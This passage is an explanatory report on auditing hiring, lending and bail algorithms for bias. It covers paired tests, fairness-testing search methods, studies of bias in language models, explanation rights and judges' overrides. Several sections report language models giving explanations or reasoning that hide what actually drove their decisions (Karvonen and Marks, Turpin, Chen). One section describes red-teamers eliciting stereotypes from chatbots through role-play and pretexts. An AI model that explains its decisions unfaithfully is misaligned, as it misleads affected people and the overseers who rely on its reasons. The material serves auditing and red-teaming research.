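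The role assigned to a model can also affect its decisions. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, had 20 models act as jurors in controversial American criminal cases and collected 432,000 decisions. The simulated jurors were generally harsher toward defendants whose background was the opposite of their own. A court seeking an impartial recommendation would not assign such a role, so this finding is better evidence about simulated juries than about sentencing tools.

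*From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026) describes a model trained on court records to predict what happens next in a case. Changing the defendant's recorded race moved the predicted probabilities by 0.0009 on average, or less than a tenth of a percentage point. Changing age moved them by 0.0017, and prior cases had more influence than either. This is reassuring about the race field itself, but the test left prior cases unchanged, and those depend partly on where the police patrol.

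### Can an auditor change race and nothing else?

Names suggest social class as well as race. Morla and colleagues checked how people perceived the names they used and found that perceived class tracked perceived race, so they treat any gap as a response to both. Class matters here because models respond to status. In Basu and Chakraborty's hiring cases, changing credentials, for example from a famous university to an ordinary one, altered 10.9 percent of decisions, while changing names or other signs of identity altered 2.7 percent.

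Names can signal class as well as race. An auditor can reduce this problem by choosing Black and white names with similar class associations, or by comparing higher-status and lower-status names within each race. But applicants cannot separate the two signals, so a man called Jamal who is refused an interview because his name suggested poverty has still been refused because of his name.

Critics also object that the test files are unrealistic. Invented résumés are tidier than real ones, and short case descriptions leave out most of what a judge would read. This could make the measured bias too high or too low. Missing credit scores may have inflated the mortgage gaps, while the COMPAS-based cases produced more changed decisions than the invented ones. That comparison is loose, because the COMPAS-based figure comes from one model and the figure for invented cases comes from 11. Real files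 with the names replaced are the best compromise, if the auditor removes other clues that would contradict the new identity.

The deepest objection is that an auditor cannot change a person's race and leave the rest of their life unchanged. Race affects where people grow up, which schools they attend and how often the police stop them. To learn how a tool would have treated the same person if they were of another race, an auditor would have to rewrite all of that, and there is no agreed way to do it. Morla and colleagues accept this and claim only to measure the response to a name.

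The lender that marks down people with cheap phones would pass a test that changes only names, so a pass doesn't rule out bias through other features. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, found the same effect in census and COMPAS data. Barach reset protected traits such as race and sex, rescored each person, and corrected the decisions that had changed. The impact ratio improved but didn't reach parity, because the remaining features carried information about the group.

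An auditor who also alters job titles or hobbies to match the new identity risks making the two applicants unequally qualified, as the "technical lead" example shows. A sensible compromise is to add the cues in layers, starting with the name, then affiliations, then neighborhood. The audit report can give the gap at each layer, so a court or regulator can decide which layers count as part of the applicant's identity. The name-only layer is usually the cleanest evidence for a disparate treatment claim, but a disparate impact claim still needs the comparison of real decisions.

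### How many pairs a one-point gap needs

The number depends on how often the two versions of an application get different answers. Each disagreement adds some randomness, so an erratic tool takes more pairs to test than a steady one. A good approximation is:

n = 7.84 × d ÷ g²

Here n is the number of pairs, d is the share of pairs that disagree, and g is the gap the auditor wants to detect. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap at the usual 5 percent significance level. For a one-point gap, g is 0.01, so the auditor needs about 80,000 times the share of pairs that disagree. The counts from Gao and colleagues show how much this varies:

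| Model | Pairs that disagreed, of 24,024 | Share | Pairs needed to detect a one-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 547 | 2.3% | about 1,800 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1,396 | 5.8% | about 4,600 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3,643 | 15.2% | about 11,900 |

A pilot of 500 pairs will give a rough estimate of the share. Without a pilot, 12,000 pairs would have been enough for every model in that audit. Detecting a half-point gap takes four times as many pairs as detecting a one-point gap.

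Several pairs built from the same job posting or court file provide less information than the same number of pairs from different ones. If each posting supplies m pairs and their results have a correlation of r, the auditor should multiply the required number of pairs, n, by 1 + (m − 1)r. With four pairs per posting and a correlation of 0.2, the auditor needs 60 percent more pairs. Testing 14 models with a strict correction for multiple tests, as Gao and colleagues did, raises the required number by about 80 percent.

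By the same formula, the 200 COMPAS-based pairs could reliably detect only gaps of about 5.4 points or more. Auditors of commercial tools often face similar limits, because a vendor may block an account after a few hundred applications. If they find no gap, they should report the smallest gap their test could have detected.

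## Searching for the inputs that produce bias

Most paired tests average over a set of applications that the auditor chose in advance. A tool can do well on that average and still treat a particular kind of applicant unfairly, because the set may contain few or no such people. Auditors can't test every possible application. *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (Du and Chen, 2025) uses one data set whose 19 features allow about 4 quadrillion different records, which would take about 130 years to check at a million records a second.

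In an adversarial search, the auditor uses each of the tool's outputs to choose the next input. The auditor is looking for the worst treatment the tool gives anyone, rather than the average, so this is a good way to find failures but doesn't reliably show how common they are.

### A toy loan model, step by step

Suppose a lender's model scores applicants by adding their income in thousands of dollars to twice their years in their current job, and approves anyone with at least 60 points. It also deducts six points from women who have been in the job for less than three years. The auditor can submit applications but doesn't know the rule. If incomes run from 0 to 99 and years in the job from 0 to 19, there are 2,000 profiles, each with a male and a female version.

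The search goes like this:

1. Pick a profile at random and submit both versions. With an income of $41,000 and 12 years in the job, the man and the woman both have 65 points and get the loan, so the auditor draws again.
2. Continue until the two decisions differ. At $62,000 and one year, the man has 64 points and gets the loan, but the woman has 58 and doesn't.
3. Change one unprotected feature by a single step and submit both versions again.
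4. Move to the new profile and repeat until the budget runs out.

At the third step, three of the four nearest profiles also fail:

| Income | Years in job | Man's points | Woman's points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $61,000 | 1 | 63 | 57 | Different decisions |
| $63,000 | 1 | 65 | 59 | Different decisions |
| $62,000 | 0 | 62 | 56 | Different decisions |
| $62,000 | 2 | 66 | 60 | Both approved |

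Only 18 of the 2,000 profiles (0.9 percent) fail. A fixed set of 200 random profiles would contain none of them about 16 percent of the time, and a set with one or two would show a gap of about one percentage point. But among profiles with incomes from $56,000 to $65,000 and less than three years in the job, 60 percent fail. An auditor who searches around the first failure will soon see that pattern.

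*Automated Directed Fairness Testing* (Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay, 2018) introduced this two-stage method in a program called Aequitas. The method works because most models give similar answers to similar people, so failures tend to cluster. The simplest version chooses the feature and the direction of each change at random. A second version learns which direction tends to produce failures, for example lowering income, and the most advanced also learns which features are worth changing.

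Aequitas found failures in all six models its developers tested, including one designed to be fair. The models predicted from US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. Up to 70 percent of the inputs Aequitas generated were failures, but that is a poor measure of how often the models fail overall, because the program is designed to search near failures it has already found.

Udeshi and colleagues are too generous when they also say that the model is fair with high probability if Aequitas finds nothing. If 1,000 random profiles produce no failures, an auditor can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 0.3 percent of all profiles fail. In a data set with 4 quadrillion possible records, 0.3 percent is still 12 trillion records.

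### From Themis to solvers

Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017) began this line of work in *Fairness Testing* with Themis, a program that samples inputs at random and changes the protected trait on each. They ran it on 20 pieces of financial decision software, 12 of which came from research on avoiding discrimination. Some of those 12 still discriminated, in one case against 98 percent of a subset of inputs.

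Most later programs kept the two stages of Aequitas and improved the way they choose the next input, according to the survey *Fairness Testing* (2022). One of them, ExpGA, uses a genetic algorithm, which combines and alters failing profiles to create new ones. *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (2021) uses gradients, which measure how strongly each feature affects the model's output for a particular person. The search can then make the changes most likely to produce different decisions. Calculating gradients normally requires access to the model's internals, so an outsider with black-box access can use Aequitas but usually not this method.

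Du and Chen's program, CausalFT, uses the training data to guide an existing search. It estimates which ordinary feature the protected trait influences most, such as marital status for age, and varies the two together. This improved the underlying search in 1,209 of 1,296 trials. However, CausalFT counts a pair of people as a failure even if they differ in both age and marital status, so marital status alone may explain some of its results. An auditor preparing a disparate treatment claim should rerun each pair with only age changed.

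None of these searches can prove that a model is fair, but a solver sometimes can. It treats the model as a set of equations and looks for a profile whose result changes with the protected trait. If it proves that no such profile exists, the model passes this test for every possible input. In *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2025) combine the two approaches in HyFair, which uses a solver to find a failure and then searches nearby for a worse one. They measure severity by counting the clearly different scores that one profile receives as its protected traits change.

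In one test on census data with 90 combinations of protected traits, HyFair found an average of 2,245 failures, of which only about four reached the maximum of 19 different scores. Sorting failures by severity like this would help an auditor who can't read thousands of them. However, the solver needs the full model and may run out of time on a large one. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025), whose method explores a network's internal branches one by one, warns that a run without a failure does not automatically prove fairness.

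*Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2025) estimates the share of all possible inputs for which changing only the protected trait changes the decision. It covers models made of many decision trees, which are popular for tables of data such as loan files. Such a model divides possible applicants into boxes, for instance everyone under 50 in two racial groups with incomes in a certain range, and gives everyone in a box the same score. The program looks for pairs of boxes that match on everything except the protected trait but lead to different decisions, and adds up their sizes. It can report a lower and upper limit for the total at any point in the run.

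The program can also ignore decisions the model makes with low confidence. That setting needs care in a loan audit, because a small penalty can change the decision only for borderline applicants. In the toy model, every failure involves a man within six points of the cutoff.

*Fairness Invariants* (2026) starts from real records, changes the protected trait on each, and uses the failures to explain and reduce the bias. Starting from real records avoids a common weakness of searches, which can produce impossible people, such as a 20-year-old with 19 years in the same job.

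A bigger limitation is that most of this research assumes the protected trait is one of the model's inputs, while lenders normally leave out race and sex. A solver, like a test that changes only names, would therefore find no bias in the lender that marks down people with cheap phones. For such a model, the auditor has to search over features linked to race, such as phone type or postcode, and then ask whether each one has a legitimate use.

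### Searching for the group that fares worst

A search can also look for groups. Suppose a résumé screener has these results:

| | Men passed | Women passed | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 90 of 200 |
| White applicants | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 90 of 200 |
| Both races | 90 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 180 of 400 |

A tool can have an impact ratio of 1 by race and 1 by sex even though Black men and white women pass half as often as Black women and white men. In 2018 Michael Kearns, Seth Neel, Aaron Roth and Zhiwei Steven Wu named this problem fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to get a desired result. It can happen by accident, or because a vendor adjusted its model until it passed separate tests for race and sex.

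Galhotra and colleagues proved that the gap between the best- and worst-treated groups never shrinks when an auditor adds another trait. In this example, the gap is zero for race, zero for sex and 30 points for the two together. Once Themis finds a gap above the threshold for one set of traits, it therefore skips every larger set that contains those traits. This cut the number of tests by a factor of 100 to 1,000 on average. But an auditor who wants to find the worst-treated group should turn this shortcut off, because the largest gap may be in a skipped set.

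When there are many protected traits, a practical method is to train a simple model to predict the tool's decisions from those traits alone. If it predicts better than chance, the people it predicts the tool will reject are a good group to examine. Kearns and colleagues multiply each group's gap by its share of the population, so that tiny groups don't dominate. Black men in the example pass 15 points less often than applicants as a whole and make up a quarter of them, so their weighted gap is 3.75 points. This weighting can hide severe bias against small groups. A group that makes up 0.5 percent of applicants would score only about 0.2 points even if the tool rejected every member.

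Searching through many groups also creates false alarms. Two sexes, five racial groups and four age bands make 40 combinations. Suppose a perfectly fair tool passes half of 5,000 applicants, with 125 in each combination. By chance alone, the highest pass rate among the combinations will typically be about 60 percent and the lowest about 40 percent. The impact ratio is then 0.67, well below the four-fifths threshold.

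*Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025) points out that search methods typically report that failures exist, not whether gaps between groups are statistically significant. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction helps if the auditor lists the groups in advance. For an open-ended search, it is better to split the data, search one half for the worst-treated group, then test only that group on the other half. However, this leaves less data for the test. With 10,000 applicants in 40 groups of equal size, the second half has 125 people in the chosen group, enough to reliably detect a gap of about 13 percentage points but not a much smaller one.

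### Realistic job details and hidden gaps in language models

A language model has no fixed list of features to search through, so an auditor can instead vary the instructions, the details of the job and employer, the format of the answer and the length of the conversation.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) showed how much details about the employer can matter. They took 111 real résumés of IT workers, changed the names and pronouns to suggest Black or white men or women, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and four open models. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short legal reminder to a long statement about equal opportunity.

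With a simple prompt, the instructions worked, leaving gaps close to zero. The researchers then added a company's name, the job's location and text about the company's culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, the gap between Black and white candidates rose to between 6 and 9 percentage points for the three commercial models, and rose from 2 to 11 points for the open model Mistral Small 24B. Across all the tests, the largest gap was 12 points when averaged over the four instructions and 15 points with a single instruction.

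The gaps always favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Removing the language about diversity on Meta's careers page, a possible cause, made little difference. Gaps also appeared when the only sign of race was membership in a historically Black college's alumni group.

The combined effects of the details would be hard to predict. Asking the commercial models for a short explanation before the answer removed the gap in the test with Meta's details, but the gap returned when the prompt also included an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. The explanations never mentioned race or gender, even for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's identity changed. Reading the explanations would not have revealed the problem, so an auditor has to compare paired decisions.

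Karvonen and Marks also tested a fix that changes the model's internal activity instead of its instructions. A model represents each piece of text as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for text about Black people and for text about white people, and used the difference between the averages to find a direction associated with race. They did the same for gender. Whenever the model ran, they moved its activations to the neutral midpoint along each direction:

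v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here v is the original activation, u is the direction for race or gender, v · u is how far v lies along u, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. If v · u is 5 and b is 2, the formula subtracts three units along u and leaves the rest of v unchanged.

The fix cut the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test, and usually to less than one. It also worked for the college clue, although the researchers had found the directions using a separate set of invented cases. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. As a side effect, one model, Gemma-3 12B, accepted 67 percent of candidates in the realistic setting, up from 53.5 percent. The researchers attribute such changes mainly to correcting the bias, but closing a 12-point gap between two groups of equal size by raising the lower one would lift the average by only six points, so the fix probably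 also made that model more lenient.

An employer that rents a commercial model over the internet usually can't apply this fix because it has no access to the model's activations. The study also left out detailed job descriptions, which a real screener would have. Its warning about method is still convincing, because the same models passed with one prompt and failed with another.

Trying many prompts brings back the problem of false alarms. Four instructions, three companies, two answer formats and two levels of selectivity make 48 combinations, and the largest gap among them will be partly due to chance. The auditor should repeat that combination with new résumés and report the new result.

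### How the choice of test can let an unfair model pass

*Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (Zollo, Rajaneesh et al., 2024) reports four case studies in which a standard test gave the wrong impression of a model. The most worrying involves automated red-teaming, in which one language model writes hostile questions for another.

The researchers had seven models write 1,000 question templates each, such as "Why do you not like GROUP people?", and replaced GROUP with "women". They put the questions to four chatbots and counted how often the answers passed a threshold for toxic language. Across the questions from all seven models, Llama3-8B looked the least safe of the four chatbots, but on the questions written by Mistral-7B it looked the fairest. A company that used only Mistral-7B to write its questions, which would have been a reasonable choice, could have reported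 that the worst chatbot was the best and released it.

The result is about offensive text, not hiring or lending decisions, but the problem applies to any search that depends on an attacker. A low failure rate may mean that the tool is fair or that the attacker is weak. Zollo and colleagues recommend using several attackers and publishing the prompts and code. A buyer or regulator could also choose the attackers, so that the vendor can't pick those that make its tool look best.

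Conversation length can also change which model looks more biased. Zollo and colleagues placed hostile questions about gay people after zero, one, three or five ordinary exchanges about mathematics or health. Gemma-2-2B looked more biased than the larger Gemma-2-9B when the question came first, but less biased when it followed other exchanges. An audit of a recruitment chatbot that interviews candidates should therefore test whole interviews as well as opening questions.

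Users can also change a model's behavior after the audit by adjusting its settings. Researchers asked the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 for pictures of women from four racial or ethnic groups and varied a setting called guidance scale. At a setting of 3, a classifier rated the pictures as similarly sexualized for all four groups. At 7 and above, it rated the pictures of Latina women as far more sexualized than the others. The equivalent in a hiring audit is to test every setting the employer can change, such as temperature or summary length.

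In the remaining case study, on hiring, five small language models summarized 250 invented résumés for a social work job, each under white, Black, Asian and Hispanic names. ROUGE, a common quality score that measures overlap with a reference summary, was nearly equal across groups for every model and highest for Llama-2-7B. The researchers then had another language model act as the hiring manager. Given Llama-2-7B's summaries, it chose white candidates for interviews about 5 percentage points more often than Black or Hispanic ones. With Gemma-2-2B's summaries, the largest gap was under 2 points.

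The hiring model was much less biased when Llama-2-7B wrote the summaries without seeing the names and the researchers added them afterward, so most of the gap probably came from the summaries. The size of the gap is uncertain because no human manager took part. But the test was clearly flawed, because ROUGE measures a summary's similarity to another text rather than its effect on the applicant's chance of an interview. Simple measures of tone, length and words suggesting reliability or emotional intelligence came closer than ROUGE to identifying the models whose summaries led to unequal interviews.

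### Red-teaming by people who face the stereotype

People who have experienced discrimination may think of situations to test that an automated attacker's model would not generate. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), Kim, Lim and colleagues recruited 20 students and graduates of universities outside Seoul, whom many South Koreans regard as inferior to graduates of the capital's universities. Each had 45 minutes to get a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini to produce harmful stereotypes about their group.

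Participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 of them successful. Many of their prompts came from their own lives. One participant, a private tutor, had heard that parents in a certain area wanted only tutors from prestigious universities, so he asked the chatbot to play such a parent after an interview. The chatbot added insults of its own about the tutor's shabby appearance and lack of confidence. Another participant asked it to list the insults a friend might face, supposedly so the friend could prepare. Participants also objected to answers that many outsiders might accept, such as advice to overcome discrimination through hard work.

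Participants' distress and negative feelings rose sharply during the session, and they came away more conscious of the stigma and believing that others saw their group less favorably. Their self-esteem as individuals didn't change significantly. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough that the researchers recommended follow-up support. Some said a successful attack hurt more because the chatbot seemed to express what society secretly thought. But many felt proud of helping to make AI safer, and 14 wanted more time.

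As precautions, the researchers screened out seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, let people stop at any time with full pay, monitored distress, and provided a break and information on free counseling. Participants received $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours, which seems low for work with these risks.

The study doesn't show whether the participants found more than outsiders would have, because it had no comparison group and the participants judged their own success. They also tested chatbots rather than hiring tools, but their experiences could still suggest good hiring tests. Based on the tutor's story, an auditor could submit the same résumé twice, once with a university in Seoul and once with a university elsewhere, to measure the effect on decisions without having to provoke more insults.

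### What one failure proves and how to count the rest

If a model always gives the same answer to the same input, one failing pair proves that the protected trait can change its decision, though not that any real applicant resembles that pair. A language model's answers can vary by chance, so the auditor should run both versions again, perhaps 20 times each. Chance is unlikely to explain a result where the man gets a yes in 19 runs and the woman in 6, but it could easily explain 12 and 9. The auditor should leave the original answers out of these counts because the search selected the pair for its different answers.

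To estimate how common failures are, the auditor needs a random sample of real applications. The auditor changes the protected trait on each one and calculates the share p of decisions that change. Themis uses this formula for the margin of error:

margin = z × √[p(1 − p)/n]

n is the number of applications, and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. If 30 of 2,000 decisions change, p is 1.5 percent and the margin is about half a percentage point. If a lender has 50,000 applicants a year, the decision depends on the trait for roughly 500 to 1,000 of them.

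The share of profiles that fail can be very different among real applicants than among all possible profiles. In the toy loan model, 0.9 percent of possible profiles fail. But suppose 12 percent of the lender's real applicants earn $56,000 to $65,000 and have been in their job for less than three years, and their incomes are spread evenly across that range. Then 60 percent of them, or 7.2 percent of all applicants, would get a different decision if their sex changed. If half of those are women, the lender rejects 3.6 percent of its applicants because they are women.

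The results of a search can make this estimate more precise. If the search found failures in a range that contains 12 percent of applicants, the auditor might test 300 random applicants from that range and 700 from everyone else. If 180 of the 300 decisions change and none of the 700 do, the estimate is 0.12 × 0.6, or 7.2 percent, with a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points. A simple random sample of 1,000 would have a margin of about 1.6 points. Undetected failures outside the range could still raise the true rate by up to about 0.4 points.

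Outside auditors rarely have the data from real applications. They can use public mortgage records or census data instead, but should say how the people in those records differ from the tool's actual applicants. Galhotra and colleagues recommend caution with a realistic sample, because it can hide discrimination against people who rarely apply. For example, if a lender's reputation keeps a group from applying, the sample will include few people from that group.

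## Testing the explanations and the people who use the score

Rejected applicants rarely see the model or an audit of it. At most they get a reason for the rejection, which they may rely on to correct an error, improve their finances or bring a claim. Auditors can test whether that reason is true. They also need to test what people do with the score, because a loan officer, recruiter or judge can add bias to a fair score or correct an unfair one.

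### What lenders, employers and courts have to explain

ECOA requires a US lender that rejects an applicant to give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. According to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the law doesn't require lenders to explain the amount or terms of credit they grant.

US job applicants have weaker rights, since no general federal law entitles them to a reason for being rejected. If an employer relies on a background report from another company, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the employer to give the applicant a copy before rejecting them. The plaintiffs in the class action against Eightfold AI argue that its scores are such reports.

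How much of a risk score defendants can check depends on the tool. Eric Loomis could check the facts behind his COMPAS score but could not see the formula. Defendants scored by the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) can redo the calculation because its developers publish the points assigned to each factor.

The EU's GDPR lets people demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes an important decision about them solely by automated means. Its preamble gives automatic refusals of online credit and recruitment without human intervention as examples. The GDPR doesn't cover prisons or criminal courts when they are dealing with offenders, so a Catalan prisoner can't use it to challenge a RisCanvi rating.

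A German woman tested this right in court after a lender refused her a loan because of negative information from the credit bureau Schufa. Schufa told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret and argued that its clients made the decisions. The lender could not have explained the formula because it had never seen it. The EU's Court of Justice, the CJEU (2023), closed this gap by ruling that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. An auditor can check whether other lenders rely on a score this heavily by counting how often they approve people with low scores.

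In the second case, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and the score it sent her showed very good credit. The court held that the company had to explain the procedure it "actually" applied, including why that score differed from the assessment behind the refusal. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because an ordinary person couldn't follow them. The court said it might be enough to tell her how far the result would have changed if her data had been different.

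An auditor needs more than that. The expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the company to disclose the customer's data, the formula, and the value it gave her for each factor. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, to check that the company had used the same formula throughout. The CJEU's version is easier for a customer to understand, but the expert's would be much better for catching a false explanation.

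### One refused loan, explained two ways

Suppose the lender that marks down people with cheap phones uses this formula and approves anyone with at least 90 points:

score = 2 × income in thousands + 5 × years of credit history − percentage of card limit used − 30 if the phone is cheap

An applicant earns $50,000, has six years of credit history, uses 30 percent of her card limit and applies from a cheap phone. Her score is 100 + 30 − 30 − 30, or 70, so the lender refuses her. The average applicant scores 120.

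| | Refused applicant | Average applicant | Contribution to the 50-point gap | Change that would get her the loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $50,000 | $60,000 | −20 | Earn $60,000 |
| Credit history | 6 years | 8 years | −10 | Have 10 years |
| Card limit used | 30% | 25% | −5 | Cut it to 10% |
| Phone | Cheap | Half have a cheap one | −15 | Use an expensive one |

A feature attribution gives each input a share of the gap between the applicant's score and the average score. In a simple formula like this one, each input's contribution is its weight times the difference between her value and the average for that input. Income contributes 2 × (50 − 60), or −20. In a more complicated model, the effect of one input depends on the others. A common method, Shapley values, switches the inputs from the average to her values one at a time and averages each input's effect over every possible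 order, of which there are 24 for four inputs.

A counterfactual explanation gives a change that would have reversed the decision, such as the applicant cutting her card use to 10 percent. This is the kind of information the CJEU had in mind. It is more useful to her than an attribution because it shows her what to do.

Both kinds of explanation can be accurate and still leave out the phone. The lender could truthfully tell her to reduce her card balance without mentioning the phone. The attribution depends on the comparison group. If the lender compared her only with other people who have cheap phones, the phone's contribution would be zero. A company can also deliberately make an explanation misleading, so an auditor shouldn't accept one as proof that a tool is fair.

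### Changing the stated reason

The basic test is to improve only the factors the lender cited for refusing a loan and see whether the decision changes. Suppose the lender cites the applicant's short credit history and high card use. The auditor resubmits her application with the average applicant's figures for both, eight years and 25 percent. Her score rises to 85, and the lender still refuses her. The auditor then restores her original figures and changes only the phone. Her score is now 100, and she gets the loan.

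Both reasons the lender gave did lower her score. But bringing both to an ordinary level wasn't enough to reverse the decision, and the lender left out a factor that could reverse it by itself. Auditors who changed only one stated reason at a time might wrongly call each one false, so they also need to change them together.

Auditors can check whether explanations are worse for one group by correcting the stated reasons in a few hundred refused files and rerunning them. If this reverses 60 percent of refusals for white applicants and 35 percent for Black applicants, the lender's explanations may omit a reason that affects Black applicants more. Black applicants may also have started further below the cutoff, so auditors should compare people with similar scores. An outsider normally needs the lender or a regulator to rerun the files, because false statements on loan applications can be a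 crime.

### Do language models reveal that identity mattered?

The evidence suggests that the reasons a language model gives for its decisions are a poor guide to how race or sex affected them. In hiring tests by Karvonen and Marks, for example, Claude 4 Sonnet's explanations never mentioned race or gender, even when the candidate's identity had changed the decision.

Miles Turpin and colleagues found a similar problem in 2023 with two older models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. They wrote ambiguous stories about two people from different social groups and added a weak clue pointing to one of them, then changed the clue to point to the other. The models sometimes both times picked the person who fitted the stereotype, relying on the clue in one version and dismissing it in the other. The models' explanations didn't mention the stereotype.

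Models that reason at length before answering don't necessarily give a fuller account of what influenced their answers. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 percent of those cases, and DeepSeek R1's did in 39 percent. The hints were mostly about the right answer rather than signs of identity, so the percentages don't carry over to hiring, though the general lesson probably does.

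An explanation that mentions race is useful evidence against a tool, but one that doesn't mention it is weak evidence in the tool's favor. The better test compares the reasons as well as the decisions across matched pairs, as Agarwal and colleagues did with mortgage applications.

### The Apple Card complaints

In November 2019, a technology entrepreneur wrote on Twitter that Apple's new credit card had given him a limit 20 times his wife's. The couple filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses share most property. A co-founder of Apple replied that he, too, had received far better terms than his wife. The entrepreneur blamed sex discrimination and complained that a customer service agent couldn't explain the algorithm.

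Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, raised both women's limits to match their husbands' within days. The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated. The department read several thousand pages of records, interviewed people who had complained, and ran a regression on the bank's decisions for nearly 400,000 applicants from the state. It found no evidence of intentional discrimination or unlawful disparate impact, and reported that men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes.

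Two people who share a bank account can have different credit records. In some of the couples who complained, only one spouse was named on the mortgage, or one had several cards and the other had one. The bank could explain every complainant's result by factors such as credit score, income, debts and missed payments.

The complaints were also a selected sample. Suppose 10,000 couples apply, and in 200 of them one spouse gets a limit at least ten times the other's. Even if the man has the higher limit in only half of these, 100 women could truthfully report that their husbands got at least ten times their limit. Readers who hear only from them can't tell how many husbands had the same experience. The complaints were a good reason to investigate, but only a comparison across all applicants could show whether there was a pattern.

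The regulator was much more critical of the bank's transparency. Customers who disliked their terms had to wait six months to appeal, a rule the bank dropped after the complaints. The regulator said the bank had seemed unprepared for surprising results and had been under pressure to meet a launch date. The bank had been able to explain its decisions to the regulator all along, so it could have prevented much of the confusion by giving customers the same explanations.

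The finding of no discrimination is credible evidence that the bank treated women the same as men with the same records, but it is less informative about the records themselves. The report doesn't give the size of the gap before or after adjusting for credit characteristics, or list the factors in the regression. If wives are less likely to be named on mortgages, a model that gives higher scores to people with mortgages will put them at a disadvantage, and a regression that controls for mortgages won't show it. The regulator acknowledged that lawful credit scoring can perpetuate past discrimination.

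### Judges who follow the score for some defendants

An audit can clear a score and still miss bias in the decision. Suppose a bail tool is equally accurate for both groups and recommends detention for 40 of 100 white defendants and 40 of 100 Black defendants:

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Tool recommends detention | 40 | 40 |
| Judge releases them anyway | 20 | 8 |
| Tool recommends release | 60 | 60 |
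| Judge detains them anyway | 3 | 9 |
| Detained in the end | 23 | 41 |

The judge overrides the tool for 23 white and 17 Black defendants. Most of the overrides for white defendants are lenient, and most of those for Black defendants are harsh. The totals don't show this difference, so an auditor has to count overrides in each direction, among people with the same recommendation. Here the judge releases 50 percent of the white defendants whom the tool recommends detaining and 20 percent of the Black ones. The z-statistic is 2.8, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The judge may have had information that the tool lacked, so the auditor should look for recorded reasons before calling the difference bias.

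*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) examines Virginia, which introduced risk scores for sentencing in the early 2000s. For nonviolent offenders, a score below a cutoff led to a recommendation against jail or prison. People just below the cutoff are much like people just above it, so a sudden difference in their sentences shows the effect of the recommendation. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. But judges followed fewer than half of the recommendations against incarceration.

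Judges deviated most from the tool for young defendants, whose age raised their scores. Strict use of the tool would have raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, but it actually rose by 4. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, so the judges weren't necessarily misjudging risk.

Statewide, the researchers found no evidence that the tool changed racial disparities, although they couldn't rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' sentences. However, the racial gap grew in the courts where the tool had the most influence. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were more likely to be lenient toward white defendants with high scores than toward Black defendants with the same scores. In the version published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac concluded that the tool had not detectably improved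 public safety or reduced incarceration.

### A randomized trial of a bail score

Records of overrides don't show what a judge would have done without the score. Imai, Jiang and colleagues studied this in a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, reported in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). Court staff gave the judge the PSA scores and a recommendation only when the case number was even.

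The preliminary data cover 1,891 cases. The judge released 74.4 percent of defendants without cash bail when the PSA was available and 74.8 percent when it wasn't. The PSA raised the share released without cash bail from 79 to 84 percent for women and lowered it from 74 to 72 percent for men, so the gap grew from about 5 points to 12. Only 400 of the cases involved women, and chance could account for a change of that size. The researchers found no substantial effect on racial differences.

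Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used a slightly updated version of the data to test whether the judge's decisions became more accurate. Nobody knows how a defendant who had to post bail would have behaved without it, but randomization still makes it possible to compare the two groups. Suppose that in each group, an unknown number, T, of every 100 defendants would stay out of trouble if released without bail. With the score, the judge releases 55 of those T defendants, so T − 55 wrongly face bail. Without it, the judge releases 52, so T − 52 do. Subtracting one from the other removes T and shows that the score spares three in every 100 defendants from wrongly facing bail.

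In the real data, seeing the score made no significant difference to the accuracy of the judge's decisions. The judge's decision differed from the tool's recommendation in about 30 percent of cases when the judge hadn't seen it, and about 25 percent when the judge had. When they differed, the tool usually recommended the harsher decision. Following the tool automatically would have led to more mistakes than the judge made, particularly by imposing bail on people who didn't need it.

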